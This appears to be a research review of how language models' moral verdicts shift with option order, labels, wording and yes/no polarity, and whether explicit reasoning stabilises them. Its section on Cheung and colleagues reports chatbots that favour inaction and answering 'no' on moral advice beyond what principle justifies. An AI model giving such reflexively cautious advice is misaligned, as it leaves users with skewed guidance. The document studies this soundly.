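# Does explicit reasoning make language models' moral verdicts robust to framing, wording and option order?

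## What it means for a moral verdict to survive a change of wording

Many people now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini moral questions, such as whether to lend money to a relative or whether they treated a friend unfairly. Researchers have tested how much the answers depend on the substance of the question and how much on its form. They swap the order of the options, reword the question or translate it, and find that the verdict often changes. Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and one might expect this to make their verdicts more stable. Most of the direct evidence on whether it does dates from 2026.

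Suppose a person is on an important call when a roommate has a serious problem. A model could be asked whether the person should leave the meeting to help, or whether the person should stay in the meeting rather than help. This pair of questions comes from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, a news report on the experiments in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). The experiments found that models lean toward "no" whichever way the question is worded. Answering "no" to both questions means advising the person to stay on the call in one case and to leave and help in the other, though the facts are the same. People lean this way too, but less. On everyday conflicts in the style of a Reddit advice forum, the gap between the two forms averaged 4.6 percentage points for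 human participants and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points across the four models.

A verdict is *invariant* if it stays the same when only morally irrelevant features of the presentation change. The verdict here is the course of action that an answer supports, not the word "yes" or "no". In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) therefore holds that a model that answers "yes" to "do you approve?" should answer "no" to "do you oppose?". This pair is slightly imperfect because someone with no opinion could honestly answer "no" to both. The roommate question avoids this problem because the person either stays or goes.

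### Scoring without an answer key

Most tests of moral judgment are hard to score because there is no agreed list of correct answers to moral dilemmas. Testing for invariance avoids this problem. If a model gives opposite verdicts on two presentations of the same question, at least one verdict is wrong. We can therefore calculate a minimum error rate without deciding which answers are right. For example, if a model reverses itself on 30 of 100 dilemmas, each presented two ways, at least 30 of its 200 answers, or 15%, are wrong. If a dilemma has no right answer, a reversal still means that the presentation determined the verdict.

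In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to rankings of moral principles. They showed five models pairs of short stories, each violating a different principle, and had the models choose the worse violation. They tested whether the choices formed a ranking and whether it stayed the same when the stories swapped places, without taking a position on which principle should come first. The ranking changed in 26 of 30 sets. The criterion is strict, because a single change in a ranking of seven principles counts, but in one set the swap moved a principle from the top to second from the bottom. The models ran without explicit reasoning.

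Passing such a test proves much less than failing it. MINT Lab, a research group that studies moral competence in language models, likewise says of its own programme that incompetence is easier to show than competence. A model that answered "no" to everything would give the same answer under any option order, paraphrase or translation, and only a reversed question would expose it. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini came close to this when Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, gave it the trolley problem (whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five). The model answered "Yes" to every wording, including one that swapped the meanings of "Yes" and "No". A model that always sided with the richer party would pass even the reversed question, despite its poor moral judgement.

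Training can also make a model's verdicts more consistent without improving its moral judgment. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue moral dilemmas from classic novels, with the model itself judging which of its arguments were better. They then tested it on other material. On deliberately ambiguous scenarios, reversing the options flipped 14.3% of verdicts before training and 6.6% afterwards. But the model's accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and its rate of siding with the narrator, whichever party told the story, barely changed (45.3% to 44.0%). Nor did the model become more consistent as a judge of arguments. It left 47.3% of pairs undecided after training, up from 33.5% before, mostly because its preference changed with the order of the two arguments.

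Four well-chosen examples in the prompt, with no training, cut the order flips further, to 2.1%. With the same examples, the model accepted the user's framing of the problem in 29.0% of advice posts, up from 5.2%. A model can therefore resist changes in one feature and still be easily swayed by another, so a result about option order is, by itself, little evidence of robustness to wording.

### Changes that should not matter, and changes that might

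The order of the options and the labels in front of them carry no moral information. Yet Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found models highly sensitive to a switch from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Paraphrasing or translating a case also adds no moral information if the meaning stays the same. That needs checking, because "took" and "stole" may describe the same event but imply different blame. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had a model rewrite everyday conflicts from Reddit, and two reviewers read 100 of the rewrites. Both judged that every rewrite kept the core conflict, and 94% passed all of the checks, including those for unintended changes and natural phrasing.

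Other changes may give a reasonable judge relevant evidence. For example, "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" is weak evidence that the speaker did. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore separate such additions from edits that preserve the dilemma. They count a change of narrator among the edits that preserve it, but this is open to dispute because a reader may fairly trust a neutral account of a quarrel more than a first-person one.

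The distinction between acting and refraining is harder still. In the experiments of Cheung and colleagues, models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it required doing nothing. Human participants chose it about half the time either way. Many moral traditions hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so sensitivity to this distinction is not in itself an error. A preference for leaving things as they are, in questions such as whether to quit a useful job one hates, is harder to defend on those grounds.

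Good judgment also requires changing the verdict when something relevant changes. A model that ignored every change would do very well on tests of invariance but lack this skill. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues tested whether models could pick out the morally relevant features of a case among irrelevant details, and several models did worse than people.

### How a model arrives at an answer

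A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "yes" has a 60% chance and "no" 40%, ten identical requests will usually produce a mixture of answers. The *temperature* setting controls how strongly the draw favors likelier tokens. A token with probability p at temperature 1 has a chance proportional to p^(1/T) at temperature T. At 0.4, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, the 60/40 split becomes about 73/27. At 0 the model always picks the likeliest token, so all ten answers would be "yes" even though the model only slightly favored it.

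In practice, a temperature of 0 does not guarantee identical answers. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) set the temperature to 0 for three of five models, left the other two at their providers' defaults, and sampled every scenario three times. Verdicts varied between samples on up to seven of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode, and some of this variation occurred at temperature 0. Huang ran everything at temperature 1. Raw instability figures from experiments with different settings are not directly comparable.

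*Explicit reasoning* is text that a model writes before its verdict. Because each token depends on the text before it, this reasoning can shape the verdict, which an explanation written afterwards cannot do. Explicit reasoning takes three forms. In *chain-of-thought prompting*, the user instructs an ordinary model to reason in writing before it answers. A *thinking mode* is a setting that makes the same model write extra reasoning first. A *reasoning model* has been trained by its developer, usually through reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that score well), to reason at length before answering.

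Asking for reasoning does not always produce it. With the lightest thinking settings available, Madur recorded an average of 33 reasoning tokens per call from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2,639 from Qwen3.5, about 80 times as many. Huang found that Sonnet 4.6 at low effort wrote no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls. If verdicts stay as unstable as before under a setting like that, the result is not evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the model did hardly any. The relevant measure is therefore *realized reasoning*, the reasoning tokens a model actually generates.

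The choice of models to compare matters just as much, because a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model can also differ in size, training data and safety tuning. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked two OpenAI models whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem. GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, said "yes" 41.5% of the time, and the reasoning model o1-mini said it 99.2% of the time. But Himmelreich gave the same prompt to GPT-4o-mini, another non-reasoning model, and got "yes" 99% of the time, so reasoning was not necessary for the result.

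Madur switched thinking on and off in each of five models. This keeps each model's weights fixed and removes these rival explanations, so it is stronger evidence, though not perfect. Google's Gemini 3 Flash can still think a little at its lowest setting, so that comparison is between less and more thinking. A model trained to reason may also carry effects of that training even with thinking off, so the switch measures the effect of the written reasoning but not of the training.

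### Flips and noise

The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which the verdict differs between two presentations. It can mislead on its own because some verdicts differ even when the model gets the identical prompt again. The share that differs in this way is the *noise floor*.

A model might give the same verdict every time on 84 of 100 dilemmas and choose at random between two verdicts on the other 16. Running the same prompts again would then change about 8 verdicts, which makes a noise floor of 8%. If 12 verdicts changed when the questions were reworded, that would be only about four more than repetition alone would produce. With 100 dilemmas, a difference of four could easily be due to chance.

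These are close to real figures. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that verdicts flipped in 12.4% of cases over all their edits to the stories, against a noise floor of 8.3%. With about 129,000 judgments, the difference is not due to chance, but the overall rate combines very different kinds of edit. Trivial edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, while changes of narrative perspective flipped 24.3%. The noise floor is also a little high, because it counts every scenario on which three runs were not unanimous, and three runs disagree more often than two do (1.5 times as often for a two-way verdict). A floor based on pairs of runs would be lower, so the trivial edits may have had some small effect even though their flip rate is below the reported floor.

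Noise floors differ considerably between models. When Huang reran identical prompts days or weeks later, the answers differed in 2.5% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Himmelreich saw a larger shift in GPT-4o, whose rate of "yes" on one trolley prompt fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, although neither the prompt nor the model version had changed. An experimenter who tests the original wording one week and the new wording the next could mistake such drift for an effect of wording.

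The direction of the flips helps distinguish random variation, which moves verdicts both ways in roughly equal numbers, from an effect of the wording, which moves them mostly one way.

### What reasoning could do to a framed question

Reasoning might cancel the effect of framing. Asked about leaving the call, a model could first describe the choice as one between a meeting and a roommate in trouble, then set out the considerations on each side and answer from that description. Asked about staying, it could write almost the same paragraph. The verdict would then depend on text that doesn't contain the frame, and flip rates should fall to the noise floor for order, labels and wording.

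However, a model may not write that neutral paragraph. Its reasoning depends on the prompt, including the slanted words, and a chain of reasoning that starts with the drawbacks of leaving may go on to list more of them. If so, the verdicts will still flip in the same direction as before, and longer reasoning will not help.

Reasoning also leaves more room for chance. A model that reasons samples hundreds of tokens instead of one decisive token, and an early sentence about duty to an employer, or about friendship, may determine the direction of the rest. This would raise both the noise floor and the flip rate, so anyone who measured only flips would mistake the added randomness for greater sensitivity to wording.

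The remaining possibility is that reasoning makes a model more decisive without changing how strongly the wording pulls it. Huang offers a way to distinguish these two effects. Let θ be the model's underlying leaning toward a course of action, on a scale from −1 to 1, m the strength of the wording's pull, and s the width of the zone in which the model wavers. The model then endorses the course with probability σ((θ + m)/s) under the favourable wording and σ((θ − m)/s) under the unfavourable one, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A small s means a decisive model. The width s is distinct from temperature, since it ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 across Huang's 23 model configurations, all at temperature 1.

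In an invented example, the pull of the wording stays at m = 0.2 while reasoning shrinks s from 0.5 to 0.05. On a dilemma where the model leans clearly one way (θ = 0.6), the two wordings give 83% and 69% before the change and practically 100% each after it, so the framing effect seems to disappear. On a close dilemma (θ = 0.1), they give 65% and 45% before and 99.8% and 12% after. An experimenter who used mostly easy dilemmas would conclude that reasoning had removed the framing effect, and one who used mostly close dilemmas would conclude that reasoning had made it much larger, although the pull of the wording never changed.

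## Option order and question wording before reasoning models

Experiments from 2023 and 2024 provide a baseline for measuring the effect of reasoning, because researchers usually told models to reply with one word or one letter, without reasoning first. Several of these experiments changed the order, labels or wording of moral questions, and one also tried chain-of-thought prompting.

### The Moral Machine and its labels

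The Moral Machine began as an online experiment that collected about 40 million judgments from people around the world. In each scenario, a self-driving car's brakes fail, and it must kill one of two groups. The groups may differ in species, age, sex, fitness, social status or number. Scenarios can also differ in whether the potential victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and whether the car has to swerve.

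Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, put such scenarios into text and gave 50,000 to each of GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 7B, and 10,000 to GPT-4. Each prompt described two outcomes, "Case 1" and "Case 2", and asked which was better. For each attribute, Takemoto computed how much more often the model spared characters with it than characters with its opposite, averaged over everything else in the scenario. A value of 0.3 for age would mean that the model spared the young 30 percentage points more often than the old.

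Most of the models favored humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do, and GPT-4's preferences were often stronger than people's. Llama 2 favored larger groups, high-status people and passengers, and slightly favored men and pedestrians who crossed on red.

Oh and Demberg reproduced the Llama 2 results almost exactly and then changed the presentation. If x1 and x2 are the two outcomes, the original prompt lists "Case 1. x1" and then "Case 2. x2". They tried three variants:

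- reversed labels: "Case 2. x1", then "Case 1. x2", so the outcomes stay in place and the tags trade places;
- reversed content: "Case 1. x2", then "Case 2. x1", so the tags stay in place and the outcomes trade places;
- new labels: "(A) x1", then "(B) x2".

When the options were labeled with letters, Llama 2 almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer. With reversed labels, it strongly favored "Case 1", whatever that case contained. Its apparent moral preferences changed with the labels, and switching to letters reversed nearly all of them.

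That reversal was odd, because a model that always picks "(B)" regardless of who is in the scenario should show no preferences. Oh and Demberg traced the problem to the way Takemoto's code generated the scenarios. "Case 1" favored the larger group in 6,256 of 8,342 scenarios, or 75%, and the split was about as uneven for age, sex, species, status and fitness. When the choice was between passengers and pedestrians, or between swerving and going straight, the same side was always in Case 1. A model that always answered "(B)" would therefore spare the larger group 25% of the time and the smaller group 75% of the time, which looks like a 50-point preference for saving fewer people.

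The same arithmetic gives a much smaller distortion in the original format, where Llama 2 chose Case 1 in 53% of its valid answers. That lean alone would create gaps of about 3 points on most attributes and 6 points on the two that were completely split. Any larger preference that Takemoto found in Llama 2 must have had another source.

Oh and Demberg then generated new scenarios in which each attribute appeared equally often in either case, and ran more models on them. Two versions of OLMo, a small open model, had almost no preferences on many attributes, and one of them chose "Case 2" 99% of the time. Larger models kept some preferences, but on many attributes these differed from the ones Takemoto had reported. For instance, Takemoto had reported that every model except Llama 2 mildly preferred to spare the less fit, against the human tendency, but on the balanced scenarios it was hard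 to conclude that the models had any preference about fitness. Even GPT-4 chose "Case 2" in 59.4% of scenarios and "Case 1" in 32.8%, a gap too large to be explained by the scenarios' content, which was balanced between the two cases.

Four open models also answered the balanced scenarios in 16 formats, which combined the two sets of labels with small changes such as a different separator or a question mark after the instruction. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest, made the same choice in all 16 formats in 12.6% of scenarios, and the other three did so in 1.3% or less. These figures somewhat exaggerate the effect of format, because Oh and Demberg sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and reported no rerun of the unchanged prompt. Much of the 11% change in Llama 3.1 70B's choices after a new separator could be noise. But noise alone cannot explain why Mistral 7B changed 78% of its choices when the content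 was reversed, since random guessing would change only half.

Mistral changed only 10% of its choices when the labels were reversed. Oh and Demberg attribute this pattern to a preference for one label, but it fits position bias better. A model that always picks the first option keeps choosing x1 when only the labels are swapped and switches to x2 when the outcomes are swapped. A model that always picks "Case 1" would switch both times.

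The flips occurred mostly where the model had little preference. Oh and Demberg took pairs of groups that differed in one of the six main attributes and counted how often the choice was inconsistent across three prompts (the original and one variant for each set of labels). Random guessing would be inconsistent 75% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B was inconsistent on average in 16% of the pairs that set humans against pets, 22% of those that set more people against fewer, and 70% of those that differed in sex. It could do the task: when one option killed people and the other spared them, it chose to spare them 94% of the time with letters and more than 99% with the "Case" labels. Llama 2 7B did so only 51.3% of the time with letters but 89.5% with the "Case" labels, so the small model's trouble was partly with the format itself.

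Oh and Demberg conclude from these results that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas. The design doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because the prompt told every model to respond with one word. The experiment shows how unstable the models' immediate answers were, but it didn't test how they would have answered with room to reason.

### A trolley study that found almost no order effect

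In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) also adapted the Moral Machine and translated their scenarios into 107 languages. As a check, they swapped the order of the two groups in 19 models' tests. The share of choices that stayed the same ranged from 87.1% for GPT-3 to 99.5% for GPT-4o mini. Oh and Demberg had also tested four of these models, though not always in the same release.

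| Model | Choices changed by swapping the outcomes, Oh and Demberg | Choices changed by swapping the groups, Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.7% | 3.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.2% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.1% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.3% | 4.9% |

Differences in design probably account for most of this. Oh and Demberg's options were several sentences long, could differ in several attributes at once and had labels, which the model used to answer. Jin and colleagues listed the groups as bullet points, such as "a boy" and "an elderly man", without letters, so a preference for a particular letter could not affect the answer. They also wrote the beginning of the answer, ending in "it should save...", so the model had to finish the sentence by naming a group. They set the temperature to zero, which removed most of the sampling noise.

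The simpler contrasts cannot be the whole explanation. Jin and colleagues' scenarios included many pairs that differed only in sex, and even on pairs of that kind, Llama 3.1 70B chose inconsistently 76% of the time in Oh and Demberg's format when the outcomes were swapped. The labels and the way of answering must have mattered a good deal. Refusals may also have raised the consistency rate if two of them counted as the same response, since newer models often declined to choose between people.

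Stability under reordering did not extend fully to wording. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 write five paraphrases of the sentence that introduces the brake failure, and tried them on Llama 3 8B and 70B in 14 languages. Any two paraphrases produced the same choice about 81% of the time, whereas the same two models kept 94% to 96% of their choices when the groups changed places. One of the paraphrases puts the two sides "at risk" where the original has one of them about to die, so a few of these changes may reflect a real difference in meaning. (The language of the prompt also affected the choices, which raises questions of its own.)

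### Letters, positions and an early trial of chain-of-thought

The benefit of removing labels appears more directly in an experiment by Zhou, Guo and colleagues, in *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. It is also the only experiment of this group that compares answers with and without reasoning. Their score is the share of questions on which a model M picks the same action before and after a swap:

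τ = (1/|E|) Σ I(M(e) = M(eᴺ))

Here E is the set of questions, e is the original prompt, eᴺ is the swapped prompt, and I is 1 when the two choices match and 0 otherwise. The flip rate is 1 − τ.

A question might offer the options "A. I assist in suicide" and "B. I refuse to assist in suicide". A *context swap* exchanges the two actions but leaves the letters in place, so each action changes position and letter. An *option swap* exchanges only the letters. A *full swap* exchanges whole lines, so each action moves but keeps its letter. A model that always picks the first line passes only the option swap, and one that always picks "B" passes only the full swap. Llama 2 13B came close to the second pattern on hard questions, scoring 18.7% on the context swap, 10.7% on the option swap and 90.0% on the full swap. Random guessing would score about 50% on each, so results this far apart indicate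 a strong label bias.

The questions came from MoralChoice, a dataset with 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, in which one action is clearly acceptable, and 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, in which neither is. In a typical low-ambiguity scenario, a teacher who catches a student cheating can either report it or physically assault the student. Zhou and colleagues also calculated an adjusted score meant to discount position and label bias. It averaged 84.8% across 12 models on the low-ambiguity scenarios and 60.7% on the high-ambiguity ones, close to the unadjusted averages of about 85% and 62%.

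For GPT-3.5-turbo alone, they also tried worked examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting) and chain-of-thought prompting. The figures below average over the swaps.

| Options | Scenarios | Direct answer | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered A and B | high ambiguity | 53.9% | 78.9% | 59.4% |
| Lettered A and B | low ambiguity | 78.3% | 97.7% | 83.8% |
| Lettered C and D | high ambiguity | 68.8% | 74.3% | 71.0% |
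| Lettered C and D | low ambiguity | 43.0% | 97.0% | 87.3% |
| No letters | high ambiguity | 71.6% | 86.5% | 70.7% |
| No letters | low ambiguity | 96.9% | 99.4% | 91.3% |

With lettered options, chain-of-thought prompting helped in every row, though by only a few points in three of the four. It did more to reduce the spread between the swaps. With A and B, the standard deviation of the three scores fell from 14.1 to 5.5 points on hard scenarios and from 22.7 to 2.7 on easy ones, so the model had mostly stopped following a letter or a position. But its average consistency on the hard scenarios was still only 59.4%, not far above guessing. Reasoning seems to have replaced a systematic error with a more erratic one. This could happen even though Zhou and colleagues ran GPT-3.5-turbo at a temperature of zero, because a small change in the prompt can produce a different chain of reasoning.

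Removing the option letters raised consistency more than reasoning did, and without the letters reasoning no longer helped. On the hard scenarios, the difference of 0.9 points is about six questions and could be chance. On the easy ones, inconsistent answers rose with reasoning from roughly 21 of 687 to 60, an increase too large to be chance. A reversal on an easy scenario means the model once chose the clearly worse act, unless some of the longer replies failed to repeat an option in the required form.

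This is weak evidence about reasoning in general. It comes from one model, now several generations old, and the prompt gave conflicting instructions. The system message said to reason step by step, but the example question still said to respond "solely" by repeating one of the options. Zhou and colleagues do not report how much reasoning the model wrote. Few-shot prompting beat chain-of-thought in all six rows, but De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues later found with another model that examples that stabilize verdicts against reordering can make a model more willing to accept a user's framing.

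Early models also had trouble describing the case in front of them. Takemoto asked PaLM 2 for a rationale along with its choice. When PaLM 2 saved the less fit of two equally large groups, it often explained that fewer people would die. It gave the same explanation after saving the smaller of two groups. Because PaLM 2 gave these reasons alongside its choice, they don't show what it would have chosen after reasoning first. But reasoning that gets the number of victims wrong cannot cancel the effect of presentation.

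### Doing nothing and answering "no"

A different problem arises when the question offers only one course of action and asks for a yes or no, and swapping options does not solve it. Cheung and colleagues examined this problem in four studies comparing GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with human participants.

The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Nine of the dilemmas set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether a household should save water in a drought, and on these the models gave more altruistic answers than the participants. The other 13, which included medically assisted suicide and whistleblowing, set costs and benefits against a moral rule. The models usually recommended doing nothing in these cases, and did so more often than the participants did. Psychologists call the preference for harm caused by inaction over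 harm caused by action *omission bias*. A second study, with 474 participants, reworded the dilemmas and found that the models also leaned toward answering "no". A third, with 491, found both biases again in everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit.

The two biases are easy to confuse, because a model that says "no" to "Should you report your employer?" may favor inaction or may favor the word "no". Also asking the reversed question, "Should you refrain from reporting your employer?", separates them. Let a be the rate at which the model supports acting when asked whether to act, and b the rate when asked whether to refrain. The average (a + b)/2 measures how much the model favors action, and the difference b − a measures its bias toward answering "no". If a is 20% and b is 50%, the model supports acting 35% of the time on average, with a 30-point bias toward "no". An experimenter who asked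 only the first question would have found 20% support for acting and attributed the low figure entirely to a reluctance to act. A model that always answered "no" would appear to have extreme omission bias on the first question, but its average would be 50%, which indicates no omission bias.

Unlike the lean toward "no", omission bias might have a moral defense. Utilitarians reject that defense because they judge an act by its consequences, but other moral traditions treat doing harm as worse than allowing it. They hold, for example, that a surgeon may not kill one patient to provide organs for five others who will die without them. On such a view, a model's refusal to cause harm in order to prevent more of it has a principled basis. The difference between the model's answers and those of the human participants doesn't show that the model is wrong, because the participants may have been too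 ready to act.

But that principle covers only actions that do harm. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), a news report for the psychology site PsyPost, the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule, a pattern that a ban on harming people cannot justify. Caution might justify some of that preference, since an adviser who knows a stranger's situation only from one paragraph has reason to hesitate before recommending something irreversible. But caution would not explain why the models were much more likely to support an altruistic choice when it meant changing nothing.

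Caution of this kind should matter less when a model isn't giving advice. An earlier version of the work, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes prompts that ask the model for advice and prompts that ask it to answer as a study participant would. Dolan reports that the biases appeared across prompting methods, so they probably do not come only from a habit of giving careful advice. In the earlier version, GPT-4o was an exception to the lean toward "no", and the published abstract attributes the lean to "most" of the models. None of the reported comparisons is between answers with reasoning and answers without it.

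In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the origin of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The first was the *pretrained* model, which had only learned to predict text from a very large collection. The second was the chatbot, which the developer made by training the pretrained model further (*fine-tuning*). The third was Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong forms of both biases. Centaur was fine-tuned too, so fine-tuning does not produce them with every kind of data. Maier, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that training a model on people's ratings of its responses is not enough to detect such biases.

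The researchers say only that the biases "likely" arise from fine-tuning for chatbots, and the comparison covers a single family of models. Fine-tuning may instead have produced part of the result by making the model more decisive, which would make an existing bias easier to see. Centaur's results count against this explanation only if Centaur was about as decisive as the chatbot. Huang's later experiments divide the yes-no bias into several parts and measure decisiveness separately.

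If chatbot training causes the biases, reasoning may not remove them, because the same training also shapes the reasoning a model writes.

### Active and passive voice, "save" and "kill"

Acting and refraining are different things to do, but grammar can suggest a similar difference without changing the facts. "The driver killed the cyclist" and "the cyclist was killed by the driver" report the same event, but the second puts the victim first, and a writer can then leave out the driver. None of the experiments above isolates the effect of this change, with or without reasoning.

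These studies come a little closer to testing the difference between "save" and "kill". Jin and colleagues noticed that models treated the word "swerving" differently from "keeping going", so they removed both from their options. They do not report the size of the effect, which would be hard to interpret because swerving is an action as well as a word. Their prompt mixed the two vocabularies, opening with an imminent death and ending by asking whom the car should save. Each option in Takemoto's prompts and in Oh and Demberg's stated both who would die and who would be spared. This balances the two descriptions, but it means that these experiments cannot show the effect of either one alone.

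Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials with nine models on four dilemmas, some about protecting people and some about harming them. The people differed in attributes such as those protected by discrimination law, and the models' preferences among them depended on the kind of dilemma. But the dilemmas describe different situations, and it may be reasonable to choose differently when allocating help than when allocating harm. A test of wording would have to keep the situation fixed, ask once who should be saved and once who should be killed, and count a model as consistent if it names a different person each time. Testing the effect of reasoning would then require repeating both questions with reasoning switched on. Neither Xu and colleagues' reported results nor the Moral Machine experiments described here include that comparison.

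## Yes-or-no questions: which parts of the bias reasoning removes

Cheung and colleagues first reported that models lean toward "no" on moral questions, but left open whether reasoning would reduce the lean. Huang tested this on 20 dilemmas from the same study, collecting 1.35 million answers from ten Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Eight of the models answered at two or more reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations.

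In each dilemma, the action favored by weighing costs and benefits conflicts with a moral rule. The topics include assisted suicide, a lifeboat and the killing of a tyrant. Several Claude models refused to answer questions about two dilemmas involving a vet, so the main results use the other 18.

### Four reasons to answer "no"

Suppose a model is asked whether it approves of helping a patient die, with the instruction to answer only "yes or no", and it answers "no". It may object to assisted suicide. Or it may favor the word "no", favor whichever answer the instruction lists last, or tend to give a negative verdict on anything. All four explanations predict a "no" to this question.

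To separate them, Huang changed three features of the question independently:

- polarity: "approve" becomes "oppose", so a model that supports helping must now answer "no";
- printed order: the instruction lists "no or yes" instead of "yes or no";
- labels: the model answers "A" for yes and "B" for no, or the reverse.

Varying the polarity and option order of a yes-or-no question gives four versions, and varying the letter labels as well gives eight. Testing every combination is called a full-factorial design. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, used this design on similarity judgments rather than moral ones. They found both position and label biases, and telling the model that the order and labels were random did not help.

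Two numbers summarize a pair of opposite questions, much as the average and the difference did for those of Cheung and colleagues. Let p₊ be the share of answers that support the action when "yes" is the supporting answer, and p₋ the share that support it when "no" is. Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋.

Here z measures the stance and b the bias. If p₊ is 0.8 and p₋ is 0.4, the stance is 0.2 and the bias is 0.4. The average share of "yes" answers is (1 + b)/2, or 70% in this example. An unbiased model would average 50%, and a negative b means a bias toward "no".

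By the same calculation, four of the five models tested in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) lean toward "yes" in English, although Braun concluded that the models lean toward "no" whichever side it supports. Braun asked them about legal texts, for instance whether they agreed or disagreed that a contract clause was valid. For the "disagree" questions, Braun compared the number of "no" answers, which mean that the clause is valid, with the number of times the models had called clauses void when offered the two options neutrally. Pairing the "agree" and "disagree" questions avoids this mismatch, and the published English counts then give b = −0.02 for GPT-4o and between +0.20 and +0.30 for the other four models. All five chose the first option (such as "valid") less often under both the "agree" and the "disagree" questions than under the neutral one, which looks more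 like a tendency to disagree than a preference for the word "no".

### From the total to its parts

Without thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a b of −0.91 when the instruction said "yes or no". It answered "no" about 95% of the time, averaged over approving and opposing. When the instruction said "no or yes", b was about −0.48. The average of the two, −0.70, is the effect of the word itself, which is the same in both orders. Half the difference, −0.21, is the effect of position, which favors whichever word comes last.

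The order of the answer options alone can determine whether a model appears coherent. Huang also tried pairs of questions in the style of Cheung and colleagues, in which one question asks about a course of action and the other about its alternative. Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking gave compatible answers to 6% of these pairs when the instruction said "yes or no" and to 67% when it said "no or yes".

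A bias toward or against answering "yes" could still come from either the word or the affirmative verdict it expresses. Having the model answer with letters separates the two. If "A" means yes in half the questions and no in the other half, and the printed order also alternates, preferences for a letter or a position cancel out. This leaves *verdict attachment*, a preference for giving the affirmative verdict itself. Sonnet 4.5 had almost none (+0.04), so its bias came from the word. It was still biased when answering with letters, choosing "B" about 70% of the time.

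GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, showed the opposite pattern. On ordinary yes-or-no questions without reasoning, its b was only −0.08, so a test limited to such questions would have found little bias. With letters as labels, it gave the affirmative verdict 71% of the time, a verdict attachment of +0.42. Values were similar with numerals and with plus and minus signs. GPT-5.4-mini also showed verdict attachment with every set of labels. Claude Sonnet 5 showed it with letters and numerals but not with plus and minus signs.

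It is doubtful that the attachment is a stable trait of Luna. If the separate pulls simply added up, something in the ordinary questions would have to cancel it, most obviously a strong pull toward the word "no". But when Huang used "I do" and "I do not" as labels, Luna leaned toward "I do" (+0.29). The verdict attachment also shrank when Huang replaced the "oppose" question with one about the alternative course of action. It fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, with uncertainty intervals that included zero, while a lean toward "no" appeared in Luna's ordinary answers (b went from −0.08 to −0.35). The large attachment therefore depends on pairing "approve" with "oppose", and Huang limits the claim to that pairing.

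### How the closeness of the dilemma changes the bias

The size of b also depends on how evenly balanced the dilemma is for the model. To measure this without yes-or-no answers, Huang had the models rate how acceptable each course of action was on numerical scales. The 24 versions of the rating question differed in the range and direction of the scale, in whether they asked about the action or its alternative, and in whether they used "acceptable", "right" or "should". The leaning θ is the average rating, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

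The ratings also depended on wording. Their standard deviation across versions was 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration. In the typical configuration, about 90% of that variation came from the form of the question and 10% from chance differences between repeats. Ratings differed much more between dilemmas, spanning at least 1.35 of the scale's two units in every configuration, so the average still ranked the dilemmas clearly.

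With θ in hand, Huang fitted the formula given earlier to estimate the pull of the wording, m, and the width of the zone of wavering, s:

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s).

With m = 0.3 and s = 0.2, b is about 0.61 on a close dilemma (θ = 0.1) and about 0.04 on a clear one (θ = 0.9). Halving s raises b on the close dilemma to about 0.86. On a perfectly balanced dilemma (θ = 0), the formula reduces to b = 2σ(m/s) − 1, so b depends only on the ratio of m to s. Reasoning that shrinks both in proportion therefore leaves b unchanged.

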